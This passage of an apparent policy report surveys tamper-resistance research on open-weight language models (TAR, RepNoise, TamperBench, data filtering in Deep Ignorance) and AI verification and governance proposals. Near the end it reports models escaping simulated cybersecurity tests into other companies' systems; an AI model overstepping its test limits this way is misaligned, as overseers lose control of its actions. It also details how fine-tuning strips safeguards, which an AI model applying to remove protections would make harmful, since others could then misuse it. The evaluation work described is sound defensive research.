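One response is to train a model so that later retraining restores its harmful abilities only slowly. Two methods from 2024 became the main test cases. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise, much as the unlearning method RMU does. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) goes further by simulating such retraining while the model is being trained.

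Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how TAR works. They start with a model that has already undergone a form of unlearning. In each round of training they simulate several retraining attacks, measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacks bring back, and adjust the original weights so that similar attacks will recover less. The method looks for weights θ that minimize

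λ<sub>TR</sub> E[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text, and L<sub>retain</sub> is low if the original model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ constants balance these aims.

The threat model is an attacker who has the weights and can retrain them, but has far less computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch.

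The original papers made strong claims. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining, based on tests with 28 attacks. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of text.

The table gives results from a later version of the TAR paper, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25. The hazardous questions come from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, and the last column is an average over 26 attacks.

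| Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

On these figures TAR was far more durable than RMU, although it cost the model almost 13 points of general knowledge.

### How the 2024 evaluations misled

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They first circulated their results in December 2024, four months after the TAR paper appeared. They tested the models that the two teams had released, using only the kinds of attack that the teams claimed their methods could withstand.

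Much of the evidence against TAR's claims came from repeating the original tests. The TAR team had reported that two of three attacks on its biology safeguard failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, varying only the random choices. The published results fell within the range they found, so the TAR team had not misreported them. But for all three attacks, the best run raised the score above 60 percent, close to that of the unprotected model.

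A single run is a poor test of a safeguard when luck plays a large part in whether an attack works, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in three, one trial will usually make the safeguard look sound, but five trials have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

Averaging the results also obscured the problem. The TAR team had itself found a type of attack that largely worked, but only two of the 28 attacks were of that type. If 26 attacks left a model guessing, at 25 percent accuracy, and the other two restored it to 65 percent, the average would be about 28 percent. That would look like success even though the safeguard had failed. Most of the 28 were also variations on a single approach, so they tested the safeguard less broadly than the number suggests.

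The question format also affected the scores. The first released version of the TAR model scored no better than chance on the standard biology test, but above 45 percent when the researchers presented the same questions as a conversation and read its full answers. It had kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. The TAR team's second version fixed this but was overcautious about harmless biology.

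The most revealing tests retrained the models on harmless material. After 100 examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions. TAR's hazardous knowledge mostly came back after retraining on text that the method was designed to preserve. Neither kind of retraining could have taught the models what they had supposedly forgotten, so the information must still have been in the weights. This agrees with Deeb and Roger's findings on unlearning.

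The claim that TAR could withstand thousands of steps was therefore too optimistic. Retesting showed this within about four months because the team had published its models and code, whereas for decades only a small group could examine the TETRA radio ciphers. The later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thanks several of the retesters.

Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly what a safeguard withstands, but they do not conclude that such work is pointless. Their example is a burglary rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use such a rating because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, which a description like "tamper-resistant" leaves out.

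### TamperBench's broader test

Retesting two methods could not show whether the whole field had the same problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests first released in February 2026, covers far more models and attacks. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Five of them were versions of one Llama model to which other teams had added defenses. Some of the tampering was harmless retraining that an ordinary business might do, and the rest was deliberately hostile.

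For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran an automated search over 40 variants and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also required the model to keep at least 90 percent of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with every request but does poorly on general knowledge. In one such case, a Qwen model's score on the test fell from 59 to 18 percent.

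All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale after at least one attack. Harmless retraining also weakened their safeguards, but by less.

The added defenses made little difference. The worst-case score was 0.88 for the unprotected Llama model and 0.87 for the version defended by CRL, a method that separates harmful from harmless activations. TAR did best, at about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and part came from failing to follow the requested answer format.

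Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defense methods themselves to each of three models, in case the defenses already built into released models had been badly tuned. None reliably withstood the attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of them reduced the Llama models' general scores to between 7 and 9 percent, yet the average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was still at least 0.70.

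Some defenses helped against much weaker attacks. With careful tuning, one method cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same tuning made almost no difference against the full-strength attack. Such a defense might still be worth having against accidental damage or an attacker who makes little effort, provided the developer claims no more than that.

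These results are stronger evidence than a single retest because TamperBench tested every model the same way and searched for the worst case. But its harmfulness score measures how willingly and convincingly a model answers, not whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. The defenses also all aimed to preserve refusal, so TamperBench did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

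The same gap between developers' claims and outside tests appears throughout the field. Papers presenting new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, at best, for methods applied after the main training. Manufacturers' tests of the M85 bomblet were similarly less demanding than combat use.

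### Leaving the knowledge out

In data filtering, developers take documents containing dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so they don't have to remove or lock up that knowledge later. The largest public test of its durability comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the full collection, and the others from versions without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

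To find those documents, the team used another AI model to list technical terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive subjects. A program then flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded everything flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

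The researchers also had to fix the test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model rates each option separately, so it cannot compare them.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not drop. Before any tampering, though, filtering was not clearly better than the best existing alternative, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder ones.

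The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the defenses added after training. The team had found no earlier study that attacked language models of at least a billion weights for as long. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

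That last result is good evidence that filtering works differently from unlearning. If the knowledge had been present but hidden, retraining on harmless data might have brought it back, as it did with RepNoise and TAR. The team left TAR out of its comparison because the method took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had already performed poorly in other tests.

The longest attack the team tried ran for 10,000 steps. That result doesn't guarantee resistance to a different attack of the same length, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks would probably recover more. The test also favored the filter, because the filter's word list came from the same collection of papers that the team later used for the hostile retraining. A real attacker might have material on subjects that the list missed.

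### What filtering does not prevent

As with unlearning, a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

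How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. The team points out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. But experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting technical papers, and a capable model might do part of that work for a novice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that no known test directly compared how well large filtered and unfiltered models search for technical information.

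The researchers list further limits. Their models handled only text, had not been trained to follow instructions and were weaker than other open models of the same size. The questions tested related knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. The filters also removed much harmless scientific text, and losing it may have effects that standard tests miss.

Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of harm. A detailed technical fact may appear in a small share of documents, so a developer may be able to remove most of them. Rudeness and a willingness to help with crimes don't depend on particular facts, and in studies, filtering toxic text did not consistently make models safer.

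O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as fill the gaps. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at guessing.

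Two papers from late 2026 give reason for caution about how far the main result extends. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. The largest filtered model needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Training the model to resist learning medicine raised the number needed to 2.09 million tokens, about 21 times as many but still only 0.01 percent of its original training text.

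These numbers measure something different from the 300 million token figure, though they look far worse. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers much faster than it learns the facts needed to answer hard questions. The subject was also broader and the models smaller. The two results are compatible, and they show how much a claim about durability depends on the measure used.

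The other paper makes a more basic point. Perfect filtering meets a condition much like the one Deeb and Roger set for unlearning:

I(D<sub>H</sub>; Θ) = 0

D<sub>H</sub> is the sample of harmful text that the developer removed, Θ is the trained model's weights, and I is again mutual information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that this condition places no limit on how fast the model can learn the harmful material later. A model that knows a lot of ordinary biology, for example, may learn it quickly. In some of the paper's experiments, a change to the weights slowed relearning even though it removed no more data and left the model's answers the same. Inspectors therefore can't judge how well a model resists relearning just from knowing exactly what the developer filtered.

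### What a step or token count means

Counts of steps and tokens are useful for comparing two defenses under the same attack, but they are a poor guide to how much compute an attack takes. The compute per step depends on the size of the model and how much text it processes at once. The *Deep Ignorance* test used 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the model's original training.

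Each of those attacks took about 17 hours on two data center chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the EA Forum, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues place little weight on the step count, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

They think the real obstacle may be the training material. Based on the cost of the WMDP benchmark, they estimate that a suitable collection could take tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A small group could plausibly manage this, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

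Computing also gets cheaper. The EA Forum essay takes estimates that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and that better methods cut the computing needed by a further factor of 3, which together make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If a safeguard has to cost at least B dollars to break for t years, and costs fall by a factor r each year, then breaking it today must cost at least

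B × r<sup>t</sup>

For the price to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to start at about $27,000 if only hardware improves, and at about $740,000 at the faster rate. The first figure is more than 100 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, and the second is about 3,700 times. The faster rate is uncertain, according to the essay, and may not apply to retraining.

Larger models might be more expensive to tamper with. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the $200 for a model with 7 billion weights would become $20,000 for one with 700 billion. If it rose only with the square root of size, it would be $2,000. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would favor the attacker. *DETER* measured how resistance changes with size, but only up to about a billion weights, so it is unknown how resistance changes at the size of the most capable open models.

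None of these sums would stop a determined government. A state with a weapons program has computing power and specialists, and very likely has better training material than any public collection. It could also train its own model without the safeguard, which limits what tamper resistance can achieve. The published tests assume a much weaker adversary. A treaty meant to restrain governments would gain little from a model that withstands 10,000 steps, or even a million.

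Resistance to retraining could do more against individuals and small groups, but only if each of them has to overcome it separately. With an open-weight model, one capable person can remove a safeguard and publish the altered model for everyone else, so the protection depends on how hard removal is for the first person willing to share the result. By contrast, an attacker who broke a 40-bit key in the 1990s could read only what that key protected, and had to repeat the effort for the next key.

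*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing resistance to retraining is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version.

### Which developers publish tampering tests

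Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw it. A test can affect the decision to release the model only if the developer runs it beforehand, and the developer has to report the results for other people to judge that decision.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documents accompanying ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only one family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of what the model could do after hostile retraining. The paper also found no such tests for several image and video generators that people often use to make deepfakes.

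Developers may have done work they did not report, and the survey does not cover models released after October 2025. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), an earlier study, similarly found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. It also noted that Meta generally gave no figures for its Llama models' dangerous abilities.

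Filtering is more common than testing. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies now use some basic form of it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The survey reports that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, so an outsider who reads only that a company "filtered" its data cannot tell whether the result resembles the *Deep Ignorance* models.

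OpenAI described its tests of gpt-oss in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Such testing has an advantage over claims of tamper resistance because it does not depend on the safeguards holding. The developer assumes that someone will remove them and measures how dangerous the model is afterward. If even the altered model could give little help with serious harm, publishing it may be reasonable however weak its safeguards are.

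That conclusion is only as reliable as the developer's attempt to make the model dangerous. A company that wants to release the model has some reason not to try too hard, and even an honest team may miss an attack that someone finds a year later. Attackers will also have better tools and newer training material by then, while the published weights stay the same.

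## Where AI rules and proposed agreements rely on technical claims

Governments already rely on technical claims about AI, although no major AI rule in the European Union or the United States yet relies on unlearning or tamper resistance alone. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must argue that their safeguards withstand retraining, and US officials use a secret test to decide which models they want to see before release. Proposals for international agreements depend on secure chips and enclosures that engineers have not finished developing.

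### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under *Article 55*, these companies must test their models against attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties still apply if a company publishes a model's weights. The open-source exemption in *Article 53* covers only some documentation, and models with systemic risk do not qualify for it.

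The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Like key length in the encryption rules, this number is a proxy that officials can check more easily than the risk itself. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the law, warned that the threshold applied to a handful of models when the law passed but might apply to hundreds within a few years. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies. The 40-bit limit became too weak as computers improved, whereas this threshold is more likely to cover too many models. It could also miss a smaller model that better training methods have made dangerous.

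CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Companies can ignore the code if they show the Commission another adequate way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, including by recalling models.

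Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as retraining or jailbreaks. What is sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. The rules list eight kinds of safeguard as examples. The first is data filtering, but to remove data that makes a model behave badly, not dangerous science. Unlearning is not listed, but companies may use other methods.

Much depends on the word "sufficiently", because the code sets no budget, skill level or number of training steps that a safeguard must withstand. Its standard for theft is much more exact. Companies must plan for attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no inside access. No published test of tamper resistance comes near that standard, since the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost only about $200 in computing. The code does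 call for model tests that match the skills of likely misusers, so a regulator could demand a more serious attack.

Several of the listed safeguards stop working once a company publishes the weights, so the developer of a powerful open-weight model would have to rely mostly on filtered data and tamper resistance, or show that the model is acceptable without safeguards. A company's case for releasing a particular model could therefore depend on tamper resistance, even though the code as a whole does not.

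The code's rules on theft also exempt a company from protecting a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little. But if one developer wrongly judges a model safe to publish, other companies also no longer have to protect their weaker models under these rules.

### US policy and the talks with China

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create "mandatory governmental licensing,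 preclearance, or permitting". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

The technical claim here is that the benchmark can identify the dangerous models. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test and the questions might teach people to attack computers. But outsiders cannot check a secret benchmark, and in the historical cases secrecy tended to make errors last longer.

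The White House showed companies the resulting framework on August 4. American open-weight models are exempt from the review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, based on American press coverage. Xinhua adds that officials may examine these models later if their abilities jump. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that this left it unclear which models it covers.

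As reported, the exemption makes more sense as a judgment that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Nobody appears to have justified it by claiming that open models resist tampering. The judgment about capability would need regular review. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the leading closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If officials notice a jump in ability only after a model is released, they cannot recall its weights.

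In a dispute with Anthropic that June, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. A company could not switch off a model that people had already downloaded.

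The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 left the same gap. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the rule covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones.

The talks between the United States and China provide even less to examine. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

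None of these phrases yet depends on a technical claim, because none obliges either country to do anything the other could check. If negotiators write human control into a treaty, they will need a way to tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine proposed. In the meantime, governments could use what *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries had already announced a regular AI dialogue and an incident-reporting channel after a summit in September.

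### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme for checking such a treaty. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Governments would have to confirm that each declared project matched its owner's description and that nobody was running undeclared ones. The scheme has six layers, each meant to provide separate evidence. The table shows what each layer assumes and which obstacles remain.

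| Layer | What has to be true | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep honest records, and nobody can alter their hardware or software unnoticed | Methods for comparing a finished chip with its design; well-tested designs that resist tampering; adoption by leading chipmakers |
| Taps on the network between chips | Both sides trust the taps, and the captured data would reveal undeclared work | Suitable taps; the method of analysis; small computing clusters that both sides can secure |
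| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Declared work can be repeated, and its expected power use matches the measurements | Tests for faked code and data; accurate models of power use; tamper-proof server enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Someone who knows of a violation is willing to report it | Little new technology needed, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | People involved in a violation cannot all hide it | Little new technology needed, but effectiveness unclear |
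| National intelligence | Agencies can find hidden data centers or other evidence | Already in use, but other governments may be unable to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified but acknowledge that these are far from devices that have survived hostile testing. They expect that governments could probably evade the chip, network and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. They call for pilot programs and for teams that try to defeat the equipment. Satellite images could supplement the layers but would provide weaker evidence.

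Six layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 98 percent. If the three hardware layers always fail together, and so do the three that depend on people and intelligence, the chance falls to 75 percent.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but some share weak points. The network taps and the sensors would probably both need trusted clusters to analyze their data, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both. Interviews and whistleblower programs could both miss a violation known only to a few loyal people.

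A rule can be flawed even if compliance is verified perfectly. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below the agreed limit on a test of weapons knowledge, but the test might be a poor measure of danger. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification.

### Where inspectors could replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government. They judge that the vast majority of the methods in their 2024 report are "not ready to be implemented" and need years of research. But they think physical access could make up for much of the missing technology.

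A government may want to know where another country's AI chips are. Each chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result. Inspectors could instead visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could start immediately if governments let them in, but they would miss smuggled chips.

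It is harder to check that nobody is using known chips for a banned training run. A data center could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat part of that work to check that the register was accurate. The owner would then have to show that the chip-hours missing from the register were too few for a banned run. Inspectors would need a separate data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

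Another option is a secure processor beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The idea resembles the self-erasing seal that Johnston's team proposed. Before any treaty relies on such an enclosure, hostile testers should get as much time with it as the government that owns the data center would.

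Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but can send only a little outside the group. That is enough to answer users' questions but too little for many groups to train a model together efficiently. This restriction would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would not have to see any code.

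Physical inspection is less useful for checking that the model a government tested is the one it uses, because an inspector cannot tell which model a chip is running by looking at the chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government. They also note that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

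Another technical claim is that test environments are isolated. It failed in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had entered other companies' systems, according to Xinhua. Anthropic said in its September account that its models did so during cybersecurity tests meant to be simulations.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice if they had the political will, which is a large condition. Worse instruments make more inspections necessary, and disagreement over how many there should be was one of the obstacles to a full nuclear test ban in the early 1960s. AI agreements could also require many inspections, because several sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together. Inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers too.

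### What the nuclear analogy leaves out

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that verification was a dominant concern in the works on international agreements.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of dealing with physical things. Under a 1987 treaty, they had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they could do so by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Inspectors can also track material by quantity, because taking eight kilograms of plutonium out of a store leaves eight kilograms less in it.

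Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector has no loss to find. Once weights are public, nobody knows how many copies exist, and any user can make more. License terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the license forbade it.

Chips are easier to inspect than software because they are physical and few companies can make them. Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers, argued in 2023 that verifying AI agreements might be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Other researchers in Hatz's review caution that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

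Even excellent chip inspections would therefore cover training much better than later misuse. Running 1,000 chips for two months takes about 1.4 million chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues have larger projects in mind. The longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is less than 1/40,000 as much. No inspection system designed for large data centers would detect use that small.

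AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and private companies lead its development. A limit that seems sensible when negotiations begin may be out of date by the time governments sign. Hatz still defends the comparison with nuclear weapons because it can also show which policies will not transfer to AI. The comparison seems most useful for deciding how to monitor large training projects and least useful for deciding what to do about published model weights.

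### Rules that allow for mistaken claims

Several proposals are meant to limit the harm if a technical claim is wrong. The EU code contains a number of them, so it is a useful example of how they might work.

The code normally requires companies to bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially, and to give those evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 working days is usually appropriate for the tests. But a company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches and finds none who are qualified, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as that reference without having gone through the code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks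 are unacceptable.

The code also requires a safety margin that takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The requirement is sensible, but no systematic record of past assessments seems to exist. A company could start one by stating in advance how long it expects its safeguards to last, then publishing how long they did.

Safety claims can also become outdated. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model would no longer hold, and update the case if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, it must also report again every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior have not changed. This exception leaves a gap, because attackers can improve while a model stays the same. The company must separately reconsider its case when new evidence undermines it, which partly fills the gap.

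Regular renewal can make a much smaller margin acceptable. At the faster of the two rates in the EA Forum essay on tamper resistance, the cost of breaking a safeguard falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A safeguard would then need about a 74-fold margin to last three years, but only about a twofold margin to last six months. Renewal works only if the company can act when the claim expires. It can't do that for a published model, so the margin has to last as long as the model is worth misusing.

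That is the main argument for staged release. Under the code, a company may first give access to selected users while holding back the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose a more general system of tiers, in which developers make a model more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. A trial period would reveal some problems while the company could still fix them. But if the trial users cannot retrain the model, the trial would not show how it behaves after hostile retraining, so someone would have to test that separately.

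### The costs of waiting and of restricting open models

Özcan and colleagues warn against waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting. They point out that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse does not show that open models are safe, and that people might recognize a model as dangerous only after it has been released and misused. The argument is reasonable, but alone it could justify restricting almost any new model, so the downsides of restriction matter too.

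Those costs are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues report nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They also cite large economic benefits from open-source software in general, but concede that few studies look at open-weight models in particular. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argues that many universities, startups and governments cannot build their own models or afford to depend on closed ones. If the United States shut down its open-weight development, these groups would probably turn to Chinese models, and China's own progress might not slow.

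Export controls have similar drawbacks. According to another Just Security article, they would require developers to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and they would do little about misuse at home.

The US government has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, though their warning may still be right.

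Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from risk review. That seems better than the White House's exemption. Most of the burdens described above come from bans and licenses, and a duty to test a model before publishing it would be a far lighter one. A company that can train a leading model can easily afford a retraining test like the longest one in *Deep Ignorance*.

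Governments could also wait too long for perfect verification. In the 1980s the US government rejected seismic monitoring as inadequate, although specialists had good evidence that the government was wrong. An AI agreement could start with chip counts, interviews and whistleblower protection while engineers worked on other verification methods. Scher and Thiergart say governments need to start some tasks early, including tracking existing chips and building mutually trusted data centers. The longer governments delay counting chips, the more unrecorded transfers inspectors will have to trace.
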